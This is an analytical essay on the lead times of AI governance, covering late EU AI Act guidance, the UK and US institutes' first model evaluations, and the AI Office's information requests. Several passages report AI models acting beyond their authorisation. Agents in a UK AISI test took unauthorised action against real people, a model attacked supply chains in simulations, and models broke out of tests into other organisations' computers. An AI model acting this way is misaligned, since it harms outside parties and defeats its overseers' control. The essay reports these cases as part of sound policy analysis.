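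A duty can apply before anyone has explained how to meet it. The duty starts automatically on the date set in the law, but officials have to draft the guidance, consult on it and approve it. If the guidance is late, companies must interpret the law themselves and risk being wrong.

| Guidance | Due | Published | Duties applied from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on prohibited practices | early February 2025 | 4 February 2025 | 2 February 2025 |
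| Code of Practice for general-purpose models | 2 May 2025 | 10 July 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
| Guidelines on the ban on AI-generated intimate imagery | no fixed date known | 2 December 2026, as a draft | 2 December 2026 |

The Commission set its own deadline for the guidelines on prohibited practices, promising in May 2024 to publish them six months after the Act entered into force. It began consulting only three months before the bans took effect and published the guidelines two days after that date. Even then, it had approved the text but not yet formally adopted it. Companies unsure whether a product was banned had to decide whether to withdraw it before they could read the Commission's view. The practical risk was small, however, because fines for breaking the bans became possible only in August 2025.

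The Code of Practice came out 69 days late but still before the duties applied. Suppliers had a little over three weeks to study it instead of the three months legislators had intended. The delay in enforcement helped here too, since the Office could not fine suppliers until a year after the duties applied.

By contrast, companies had only draft guidelines when the ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images began to apply. The Commission published the draft that day and invited comments until 8 January 2027, as The Brussels Times (2026) reported, so the final version must come at least five weeks after the ban. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. Much of the ban is clear without guidance, such as its application to apps sold for undressing people in photographs. The difficult cases are general image generators, whose makers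 need to know how much they must do to prevent misuse.

A draft shows which way the regulator is leaning, but it is a weaker milestone than a final text. When the Act's transparency rules began to apply in August 2026, the guidelines on them were still a draft, although more than 180 organisations had signed a code of practice on labelling AI-generated content. The guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were also still a draft, although the Act as passed in 2024 had set a deadline of February 2026 for them.

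For high-risk systems, the legislators instead postponed the duties, partly because the technical standards were late. The Commission had proposed that the duties start six or twelve months after it formally decided that companies had adequate support, and no later than December 2027 and August 2028. The legislators kept those two dates but dropped the requirement for a Commission decision. That requirement would have given the completion of guidance and standards a legal effect of its own, but it would also have let the Commission bring the duties forward or hold them back by deciding when its own preparations were good enough.

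Publishing guidance shows that an institution can interpret a law and finish a document, but not that it can check whether anyone follows it. Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice in a process organised by the AI Office, which published the code almost thirteen months before it could investigate a supplier. The Commission wrote the guidelines on prohibited practices, but national authorities enforce the bans for most AI systems, and some member states had not yet designated their authorities.

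### A reporting law that waits for its definitions

Companies have no duties under the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which became law in March 2022, until the responsible agency's final rule takes effect, as Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) explains. The rule will determine which companies must report and which incidents count. Companies in sectors such as energy, finance and health care will then have to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), generally within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24 hours. In the EU, by contrast, when guidelines are late, companies already have a duty and must interpret it alone.

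CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024. It then missed target dates in October 2025, May 2026 and September 2026, according to Poireault's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026). According to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), the agency sent its final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still under way in mid-November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expected the rule to take effect in early 2027. If the endpoint is the start of the reporting duty, the law is a censored case, because the duty had not started by November 2026, when the lead time was already more than four and a half years.

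Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, uses the cyber law as a warning for AI policy. OpenAI's proposal for a federal AI law does not define terms such as "severe risk", and Khan noted that four years after the cyber law passed, there was still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident. The cyber law's term is actually "covered cyber incident", and CISA has proposed a definition, which covers incidents that cause, for example, a substantial loss of confidentiality or a significant disruption of operations. But Khan is right that the definition was unsettled. Companies objected that the proposed definition would flood the agency with reports of minor incidents, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), and the agency held further public meetings on the rule in the spring of 2026.

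The definition also affects how many staff the agency needs. CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, and a broad definition could bring in many times more reports from them than a narrow one. Until CISA settles the definition, nobody can say with much confidence whether it has enough people to read the reports.

CISA already receives voluntary reports through an online portal, and on 9 November 2026 it introduced a more detailed form that should make it easier to connect related attacks. The 2022 law does not yet require any company to fill in the form.

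## First evaluation

The natural endpoint for an evaluation institute is its first test of a model, but "first evaluation" can refer to several events, some of which require much more of an institution than others. Staff can test a publicly available model, test one before its release, publish their findings, or find something that makes the developer change its plans. They can also test a model without its developer's agreement. In Britain and the United States, some of these events happened many months apart.

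### The dates of two institutes

The British institute began as a taskforce of officials. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) dates its creation to April 2023, a month before Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. But Hogarth (2024), the institute's chair, wrote in *AI Safety Institute* on 5 February 2024 that the organisation had been operating for almost eight months, which suggests a start in June 2023. Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. It was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

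The United States also announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* already listed it as a partner. The Trump administration renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

| Event | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| Government announces the body | April 2023, as a taskforce | November 2023 |
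| Companies agree to give access | June 2023 (date announced) | August 2024 |
| First known test before a model's release | by 5 February 2024 | by 22 October 2024 |
| First published results | 20 May 2024 | 19 November 2024 |
| First published results of a test before release | 19 November 2024 | 19 November 2024 |

The British institute tested unreleased models before it published anything, and its first published results covered models already on the market. Hogarth announced in February 2024 that testing before release had begun, but he did not name any models. TIME later reported that the institute had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its launch. Google opened that model to the public three days after Hogarth's announcement, so its test may be one of those he meant.

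Under a loose definition, UK AISI's first evaluation took place before the institute existed. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes work that the taskforce did before the Bletchley summit. With the security firm Trail of Bits, the taskforce had experts judge how far language models could help a novice carry out a cyberattack. It also tested models from 2021 to 2023 on 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5 to 60 per cent. However, the institute wrote that its summit demonstrations were meant to show policymakers the state of the field and were not robust evaluations research.

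### What each kind of test proves

To test a public model, an institution needs some computing power and people who can design and run tests. The British institute showed it had both in April 2024, when it tested publicly available models for skills in hacking, chemistry and biology, for their ability to act autonomously, and for the strength of their safeguards. UK AISI's *Our fourth progress report* announced the results on 20 May. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that the five models were identified only by colour names. The institute would not say which companies had made them, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*, so nobody outside could repeat the tests on the same models.

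A test can also be mainly practice for the institutes running it. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran three standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had already released for anyone to download. They wanted to learn how to test together, not to produce new findings about the model. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute, acknowledged that some of the benchmarks were probably too easy to separate good models from better ones.

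Testing before release is more demanding, because the developer has to hand over an unfinished or secret product and the testers have to finish before the launch. The first such test with published results was a joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model on 22 October 2024. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirms the joint test.

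US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* shows what the two institutes could do by then. They separately tested the model's safeguards and its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and compared it with three other models. The model solved 32.5 per cent of US AISI's 40 public hacking challenges, while the best of the other models solved 35 per cent. UK AISI used 47 challenges, most of them private. The new model solved 36 per cent of those at apprentice level, compared with 29 per cent for the best of the other models. The two institutes thus ranked the model differently, although the differences may be within the margin of error. Both got past its safeguards. They called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

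Publication lets outsiders judge the methods, though only partly, since the British institute did not publish its biology results. The joint reports came too late to inform anyone deciding whether to use the models on the day of release, because the one on Claude appeared four weeks after launch and the one on OpenAI's o1 appeared 13 days after. Published reports also understate how much an institute does. By January 2025 the British institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch, according to TIME, and it often disclosed neither the results nor what the companies had done about them. A publication date therefore shows only that an institute had started testing by then.

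The best evidence that tests change anything comes from developers, who have an interest in advertising their cooperation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that both institutes examined several versions of a misuse filter before the company released models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and that the company strengthened its defences as a result. Improving a filter is a smaller concession than postponing a launch, and it is hard to find a clear public case of a government test stopping or delaying a release.

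It would be odd to require that a developer change something in response to a test before an evaluation institute counts as operational. The British institute said in February 2024 that it does not declare any system safe and is not responsible for developers' release decisions. According to TIME, the test of Gemini Ultra found no significant new risks, so there may have been nothing for Google to change. An institute that tests well is operational even if it finds few problems.

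Testing a model without the developer's consent shows that an institution does not depend on goodwill. For some models this requires no legal power, because anyone with enough hardware can run a model once its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. In July 2026 the British institute and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found it weaker at hacking than the leading closed American models. They may have been in touch with Moonshot, but they did not need its permission. This approach works only after release and only for open-weight models.

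### The access that companies promised

In June 2023 Sunak announced that the three companies would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. His staff were still working out what that meant, according to TIME. The government asked for the models' weights, which the companies regarded as their most valuable property and would not hand over. Officials then realised they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, and dropped the request.

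They still worried that a developer could watch the tests and adjust its model to pass them. As a compromise, the two sides agreed that the companies would keep no logs of the institute's tests, and in return the testers would not type classified information into the models. The testers would instead ask about a harmless virus, for example, and infer from the answers how much a model could help with a dangerous one.

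In the spring of 2024, journalists reported that three of the four leading developers had not given the institute access before release, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* recounted that May. The reports fit poorly with Hogarth's statement three months earlier that the institute was testing unreleased models from "leading AI companies", in the plural. People close to the institute and the developers also disputed the reports, but only anonymously and at second hand. The wording of the promise makes it hard to tell who was right, since a company could claim to have given early access without sharing every new model before launch. Nine companies had made a clearer commitment at Bletchley, where they agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release.

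The institute completed few tests at first. In *Jade Leung*, a 2024 profile of the institute's chief technology officer, Perrigo counted two completed pre-release tests.

A developer that has given access once might not do so again. Google DeepMind, which had let the British institute test Gemini Ultra, released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (Nolan, 2025) reported that 60 parliamentarians had signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments by leaving out key safety information. The company replied that it had shared the model with the institute, but it had not done so before the release.

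### What the two institutes can do in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public because of its hacking abilities. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and that it released its findings within six days. UK AISI dates the findings to 13 April. By then it had built simulated company networks for models to attack. One attack takes 32 steps and would take a skilled human about 20 hours.

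On 28 September 2026, UK AISI published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that examined the model's behaviour as well as its capabilities. In simulations, Astra attacked software supply chains without authorisation more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. To make that comparison, the institute needed a test it could repeat on successive models, and a single first evaluation gives no evidence that an institution can do this.

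The institute also had a serious failure in 2026, which showed that an institution can run dangerous tests before it can reliably contain them. During a routine hacking test, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident, tightened the security of its tests, and published an analysis of why the model involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5, behaved that way.

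CAISI has a narrower legal and financial basis. Its mandate comes from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. Lawmakers have drafted bills to establish it permanently in law, but none had passed by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI is the US government's main contact for companies that want their commercial systems tested, and it focuses on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

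On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, alongside renegotiated ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weakened or missing safeguards, which lets testers see what a model can do when safeguards don't limit it. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

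The New York Times reports that CAISI has about $10 million in funding for 2026, while the British institute has £360 million in government money. The British figure probably covers several years, so the annual gap is smaller than these figures suggest, though still large.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House also completed a voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models. The White House had still not published the text on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not tell what the framework added to CAISI's existing agreements.

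### Legal power without a model to test

The AI Office struggled to obtain Mythos and other advanced models before its power to evaluate models took effect in August 2026. The Next Web reported that the Office's outside evaluators had trouble too. Meanwhile, an institute in London had tested Mythos within days, although it had no power to compel anyone. The Commission promised a blueprint for how developers should provide structured access to their models.

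In CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up the British institute, credits its success to early political support, freedom to operate, funding and talented staff. The article adds that hiring from the leading developers helped to build trust. Another likely reason is that the institute cannot punish anyone. A developer that showed Mythos to the AI Office in the spring of 2026 would have been showing it to an authority about to gain the power to fine the developer.

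The Office's new powers should matter most when a company refuses to cooperate, but there is no public sign so far that the Office has used them to evaluate a model. It began by requesting information. This order follows from the Act, because Article 92 provides for evaluations mainly where the information a company has supplied is insufficient or where the Office needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Office may have started an evaluation without announcing it, but on the public record it is a censored case for this milestone.

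### Whether voluntary testing counts as governance

Critics argue that voluntary testing is not governance because a company can end it whenever the results become inconvenient. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained in 2024 that testing had no enforcement power behind it. Evaluators it interviewed thought that current methods served companies better than regulators or the public.

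The British record gives this objection some support. Officials dropped their request for model weights partly because they thought staying on good terms with the companies mattered more than winning the argument. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that such a relationship is "hard to avoid" in a purely voluntary regime. The institute also receives no information about how companies train their models. Dependence on the companies' goodwill could make a tester more cautious about what it requests and publishes, even if no company ever withdraws access.

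*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) borrows a definition of accountability with three conditions: others can observe what an organisation does, a competent body can make it justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. A voluntary institute partly meets the first condition, can ask for a justification only as long as the company is willing to talk, and cannot impose consequences.

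Defenders of the institutes reply that a government needs to understand a technology before it can regulate it well, and that voluntary testing can provide that understanding years before a law could. Reflecting on its first year, UK AISI argued that its tests give governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when and how to intervene". The dates support this argument. The British institute was testing unreleased models by February 2024, almost 30 months before the AI Office could demand a model for evaluation. If Britain had waited for a law, it might have tested no models in that time, since the binding rules Labour promised before the 2024 election had not reached Parliament by January 2025.

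Voluntary access has also lasted better than the objection suggests. CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic survived a new president, a change in CAISI's name and a renegotiation. Anthropic kept its agreement even while it was in court with the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply chain risk in March 2026. Political interference may threaten the testing as much as the companies do. CAISI's previous director, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job after four days, reportedly because White House officials disliked his ties to Anthropic.

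The reply holds for institutions meant to gather information, but not for those meant to control releases. A government that wants to know what new models can do has a working institution once several developers let it test before release and keep doing so, whether or not a law requires it. That access isn't enough for a government that wants to stop a dangerous release, however good the tests are. Calling both "governance" obscures this difference, which greatly affects how early the work has to start.

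### A compulsory test with a deadline

Making the test compulsory removes the company's option to refuse, but the evaluator still has to carry it out. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal AI law, for example, would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release, and the developer would have to disclose the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed the law's deadline for lack of staff, hardware or time, the developer could release the model without penalty.

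Khan points out that such a requirement covers only as many models as CAISI has the capacity to test. Suppose the limit is 30 days and CAISI can complete two tests in that time. If developers submit five models in a month, three can legally go on sale untested. Once submissions exceed CAISI's capacity, each additional model lowers the share it tests. The rule is therefore weakest when many companies release models at once, which is also when a government would most want to know what is coming.

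This problem is different for a voluntary institute, because it can choose which models to test. In February 2024 the British institute acknowledged that it could not test every released model. It selected those it thought most likely to be dangerous, using estimates such as how much computing power went into training them. An evaluator with a legal duty to test every model above a threshold has less freedom to select, but it can still meet the deadline by testing less thoroughly. The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was preliminary because time was short, yet it might have satisfied a law that required only a completed evaluation.

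More money would help. Khan estimates that a draft House bill implies funding of roughly $100 million a year, about ten times what CAISI receives in 2026. She expects the main constraints to be pay for scarce experts, who can earn more in industry, and the cost of secure facilities for classified work.

OpenAI's proposal partly accounts for this, since the compulsory test would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, but someone would have to decide when it did. OpenAI also wants the federal law to displace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if this happened before CAISI was ready, the country would have neither the state laws nor a working federal test.

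Khan suggests a different default for missed deadlines, such as a limited extension instead of automatic permission to release. A shortage of testers would then affect developers first, giving them a reason to press for a better-funded evaluator. But a government could also hold back a product by understaffing the office that tests it, a risk that OpenAI's design avoids. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days after OpenAI's, goes further and would let the government block or reverse the release of models that fail their tests. An evaluator with that power would need enough staff to test each model on time and enough confidence in its methods to defend a refusal.

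## First enforcement

An evaluator without legal powers has to rely on the company to act on test findings, but a statutory regulator can require it to. The AI Act gives the AI Office several ways to do this, from a letter with a deadline to a fine, and years may pass between the first use of the mildest and the first use of the harshest. A statement that "enforcement has begun" could refer to any of them.

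### From a conversation to a fine

The process usually starts with informal technical compliance dialogues, in which officials discuss with a company how it assesses and reduces the risks of its models. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues the Office's "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where they are not sufficient.

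The mildest formal power is to request information, under Article 91 of the Act. The next is to evaluate the model itself, under Article 92. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets detailed rules for evaluations, which go well beyond what the British institute obtained by agreement. The Commission may demand a model's weights and source code, and any level of access that the company's own employees have. It may also require the company to switch off logs that would record the tests. However, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the Commission was still building the secure environments in which it would run such tests.

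Under Article 93 the Commission can then "request" changes, up to withdrawing the model from the market. A company that ignores the request risks a fine, so in practice it is an order. If a company offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and take the matter no further. Christoph points out that it settles competition cases in much the same way.

A fine takes longer because the company has a right to defend itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The implementing regulation gives the company at least 21 days to reply in writing, and access to the Commission's file. It also adds a formal stage that the Act barely mentions, the opening of proceedings. The Future of Life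 Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* dates the regulation's entry into force to 10 August 2026. For the eight days before that, the Commission could in theory fine a model supplier but had no procedure in force for doing so. The gap had no practical effect, since no case could have been ready by then.

| Step | What the company must do | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
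|---|---|---|
| Compliance dialogue | nothing, legally | since August 2025 |
| Request for information (Article 91) | answer by the deadline | August 2026 |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | give access to the model | none |
| Measures (Article 93) | change, restrict, withdraw or recall the model | none |
| Opening of proceedings | prepare a defence | none |
| Fine (Article 101) | pay, or go to court | none |

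The Commission does not have to take these steps in order. It can investigate before it opens proceedings. If it sees an urgent risk of serious damage, it can provisionally keep a model off the market on prima facie evidence of a breach. The Office's first major enforcement action could therefore come before any finding against a company.

If first enforcement means the first use of a legal power on a company, a request for information qualifies and a compliance dialogue does not. That is a reasonable place to draw the line, because a company can breach the law just by ignoring a request. But a request requires much less of the regulator than a fine does. To send a request, the Office has to know whom to write to, what to ask and which article to cite, but it does not have to prove anything. To impose a fine, it has to establish a breach, answer the company's lawyers and be ready to do both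 again in court. It would be better to record the first use of a power and the first sanction separately, because a single date for "first enforcement" conflates two very different levels of ability.

### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in two sets, according to Mondaq. In one, it asked developers of advanced models about safety, security, testing by outside experts and how they monitor models after release. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies for detailed summaries of their training data and an account of how they comply with EU copyright rules. These companies had neither published such summaries nor taken part in the informal dialogues.

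The number of recipients is uncertain. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* gives "more than thirty" as the total for both subjects, while Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) connects the same number to safety and security and adds that Chinese companies were among the recipients. The Commission did not publish a list. It is reasonably clear that the Office wrote both to companies it already knew and to companies that had stayed away.

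The sources also disagree about the day. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives 24 August and quotes the document's heading, which suggests he has seen one of the requests. Mondaq gives 29 August, which was a Saturday. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen wrote about the Office's aims on LinkedIn that weekend, so 29 August is more likely the day the news got out. The Commission confirmed the requests to journalists on Tuesday, 1 September. The Office may have sent the two sets on different days, but 24 August is the better date for the first.

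Mätzler quotes the heading "Simple request for information", which raises the question of whether companies had to answer. In EU competition law, the Commission can request information through either a simple request or a formal decision. A company may decline to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. According to Mondaq, the AI Act now has the same two forms for *AI systems* that the Office supervises, such as a chatbot whose maker also built the underlying model.

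For *models*, by contrast, Article 91 provides for only one kind of request, and its fifth paragraph requires the provider to supply the information. Article 101, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, lists failure to comply with such a request as a ground for a fine, separate from giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The August questions concerned duties that the Act places on model providers, so they almost certainly rested on Article 91. If so, the requests were binding, whatever heading the Office gave them. The heading may still reflect the Office's intentions, since the Office might plan to send a sterner letter before fining a provider that doesn't reply.

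The maximum fine for ignoring a request is 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, the same as for every other breach listed in Article 101. Christoph understates it as 1 per cent or €7.5 million, figures that resemble those for companies that mislead national authorities about AI systems.

### Whether the Office opened an investigation in October

In mid-October 2026 several outlets reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had disclosed over the summer that their models had broken out of tests and into other organisations' computers. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) both used the word "investigating". Anyone compiling dates from headlines would have recorded a new enforcement step in October, probably a formal one.

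In October, Virkkunen told a conference in Dublin that the Office had sent requests about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", which are the subjects of the August letters. cash.ch noted that the Commission had earlier confirmed more than 30 requests without naming a recipient, so the new information was probably the names of two recipients.

Some reports suggest the requests were new. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), summarising Euronews, linked them to the summer's two incidents and to the Office's dissatisfaction with what the companies had volunteered. Punto Informatico said they followed advice from the Scientific Panel's 9 October meeting. But Arab48 reported on 11 October that the Commission was already reading replies to the August letters, and Virkkunen later gave a clearer sequence of events.

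Virkkunen described the requests to four journalists in Lisbon in early November. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that the first letters had asked about outside testing and monitoring, and that the Office was analysing the companies' answers. On Friday 6 November, the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, this time about the incidents: how many there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models had caused them. There were thus two rounds of questions, in August and November, and the October reports almost certainly describe the first. Virkkunen did not make clear whether the November questions were another formal request under Article 91.

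Neither round was a formal proceeding. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI e Anthropic nel mirino UE* was one of the few reports in October to warn readers that nobody had officially announced one. On 4 December ynet's *דיווח* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month. The Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) carried the same news via Reuters, so both accounts rest on the Bloomberg report. At that point the Commission had announced neither a proceeding nor a fine under the rules for general-purpose models, so the Office was a censored case for both milestones.

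Any proceeding over the incidents will also have to settle whether the Act's exemption for testing covers them. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico expects this broad reading to lead to the first court fights. The Commission can point out that the exemption in Article 2 does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But an escape is hardly a planned test, and a court might think that the legislators meant only planned ones. The Office could investigate competently and still lose on this point, which would delay a first upheld fine without showing that the Office was badly staffed or slow.

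### Insider trading laws before and after the first prosecution

The best evidence that passing a law and enforcing it have different effects comes from stock markets. In *The World Price of Insider Trading* (2002), Utpal Bhattacharya and Hazem Daouk studied laws against insider trading, which is buying or selling shares using information that the public does not have. At the end of the 1990s, 87 of the 103 countries with stock markets had such a law, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone under it. Before 1990, the figures were 34 and 9.

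To find out whether investors cared about the difference, Bhattacharya and Daouk looked at the cost of equity, which is the return investors demand for holding a company's shares. An investor who suspects they are trading against insiders will pay less for a share, and so demands a higher return. If a law makes insider trading rarer, the cost of equity should fall, making it cheaper for companies to raise money.

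The design uses two dates for each country, the year it passed the law and the year of the first prosecution. The statistical model compares the cost of equity before each date with the cost from that date on, while allowing for other influences such as risk and how easily investors can trade shares. Because countries passed and first enforced their laws in different years, a worldwide rise or fall in share prices should not by itself produce the result. Nobody can observe the cost of equity directly, so Bhattacharya and Daouk estimated it in more than one way, such as from share returns and from dividend yields.

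"The World Price of Insider Trading" (Bhattacharya and Daouk, 2002) found no significant change in the cost of equity after a country introduced its insider trading law, but a significant fall after the first prosecution. A dataset that recorded only enactment would have counted 87 countries as having dealt with insider trading, although investors apparently did not believe that most of them had.

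It is less clear that the prosecution caused the fall. Twenty-nine of the 38 countries brought their first case in the 1990s, when many governments were also opening their markets to foreign investors, selling state companies and improving accounting rules. Any of these changes could have made shares cheaper to issue. A government able to convict an insider has probably also improved its courts and its market regulator, and investors may have been responding to those improvements. Statistical controls can account only for influences that someone has measured. The lack of an effect from enactment also doesn't prove that laws do nothing by themselves, since investors may have expected a law and adjusted before it passed.

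Some of this matters less for choosing an endpoint than it would for a minister deciding whether to prosecute. Even if the first case had no effect of its own and just happened at about the time the regulator became competent, it would still be a good sign of when the institution started to work, and enactment would still be a bad one. The more damaging possibility is that a general opening of the economy, which had little to do with the regulator, led to both the prosecution and the lower cost of equity.

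Bhattacharya and Daouk returned to the same data in *When No Law is Better Than a Good Law* (2009) and found that the cost of equity rose in some countries that passed an insider trading law but did not enforce it. They argue that this happens because honest traders obey even an unenforced law while dishonest ones ignore it, so the law removes competition for the people it was meant to stop. Something similar could happen with AI if careful developers spend months on legally required safety testing while careless ones skip it and release first. This is only an analogy, and AI regulation has no equivalent of a share price to show whether people believe in the regulator.

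The analogy is also limited in the other direction, because a prosecution accuses a particular person of breaking the law and a request for information does not. Arab48 rightly stressed that the August letters did not establish any violation. The stock-market result is therefore evidence about something closer to the opening of proceedings or a fine, and only weak evidence about the effect of the letters.

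### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

Bhattacharya and Daouk could at least see whether a country had a law and whether it had prosecuted anyone under it. With some AI laws, outsiders cannot tell whether companies are breaking the rules, so it is very hard to judge a regulator that has punished nobody.

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or sorts candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor check it for racial and gender bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city passed the law in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023.

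In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked how many employers were visibly following New York City's Local Law 144. They had 155 student investigators search the websites and job advertisements of 391 employers, much as an applicant would. The students found audit results from 18 employers, under 5 per cent, and notices to candidates from 13.

The study does not show how many of the 373 employers were breaking the law. Some may not use hiring software at all. Others may use it in ways the law does not cover, because the law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. The city's rules define this phrase narrowly, so an employer may not need an audit if its recruiters give the software's score no more weight than anything else. The employer makes that judgement itself and does not have to tell anyone. An employer may also notify candidates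 by email, and a student checking its website would not see that notice.

The true rate of compliance could therefore be almost anything. The 18 published audits would mean 90 per cent compliance if only 20 of the 391 employers used tools that the law covers, but 6 per cent if 300 did. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that a missing notice does not show whether an employer complied. A larger sample would not solve the problem, because it results from the law's design. A register of employers that use hiring software, including those that believe they are exempt, would have made it possible to count how many the law covers.

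The department was better placed than the students because it could question employers. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, found that the department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. The low count is weak evidence that applicants were satisfied, because when the auditors made test calls to the city's general helpline, three-quarters of the calls about hiring software did not reach the right place. Applicants also rarely know that software has scored them, so few would have thought of calling.

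The department had reviewed 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. These findings have the same limits as the student study, and some of the 17 may have had a good explanation. But a difference in sample cannot explain the gap, and the department probably had not looked very hard. It had a law in force, an enforcement date, powers and a complaints channel, so it could have met most of the milestones on a checklist.

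### Success without fines

A regulator that has fined nobody may have persuaded every company to obey, or it may have done nothing. Supporters of quiet regulation are right that the number of fines does not show which. Companies often correct a fault when an official asks about it, and a regulator that fixes a hundred problems by telephone may do more good than one that takes three years to win a single case. A target for fines would also encourage officials to pursue small, easy breaches.

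The closest precedent for the AI Office's work is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because the Commission itself investigates and fines companies under it. Critics accuse the Commission of hesitating to enforce the act. The Commission replies that its decisions have to survive in court and that it wants better services more than it wants penalties, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. By early December 2026, it had opened more than a dozen proceedings and reached 20 preliminary findings of a breach, but had fined only X, Temu and AliExpress.

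A count of fines leaves out changes that a regulator obtains without imposing one. On 30 November 2026 the Commission closed part of a case against Meta without a penalty after the company agreed to make it easier for people to report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram, as CNA's *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads* reported. Three days later the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over fraudulent advertisements, in another part of the same investigation. The threat of a fine of up to 6 per cent of turnover presumably contributed to Meta's concession on reporting, and companies take such a threat more seriously once a regulator has fined someone.

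The main duties in the EU's Digital Services Act applied to the largest platforms from late August 2023. The Commission sent X, Elon Musk's social network, a request for information in October 2023 and opened proceedings that December. It issued preliminary findings in July 2024 and imposed the first fine under the Act, of €120 million, in December 2025, almost 26 months after the request. At the same pace, a case that began with the AI Office's letters of 24 August 2026 would lead to a fine in the autumn of 2028.

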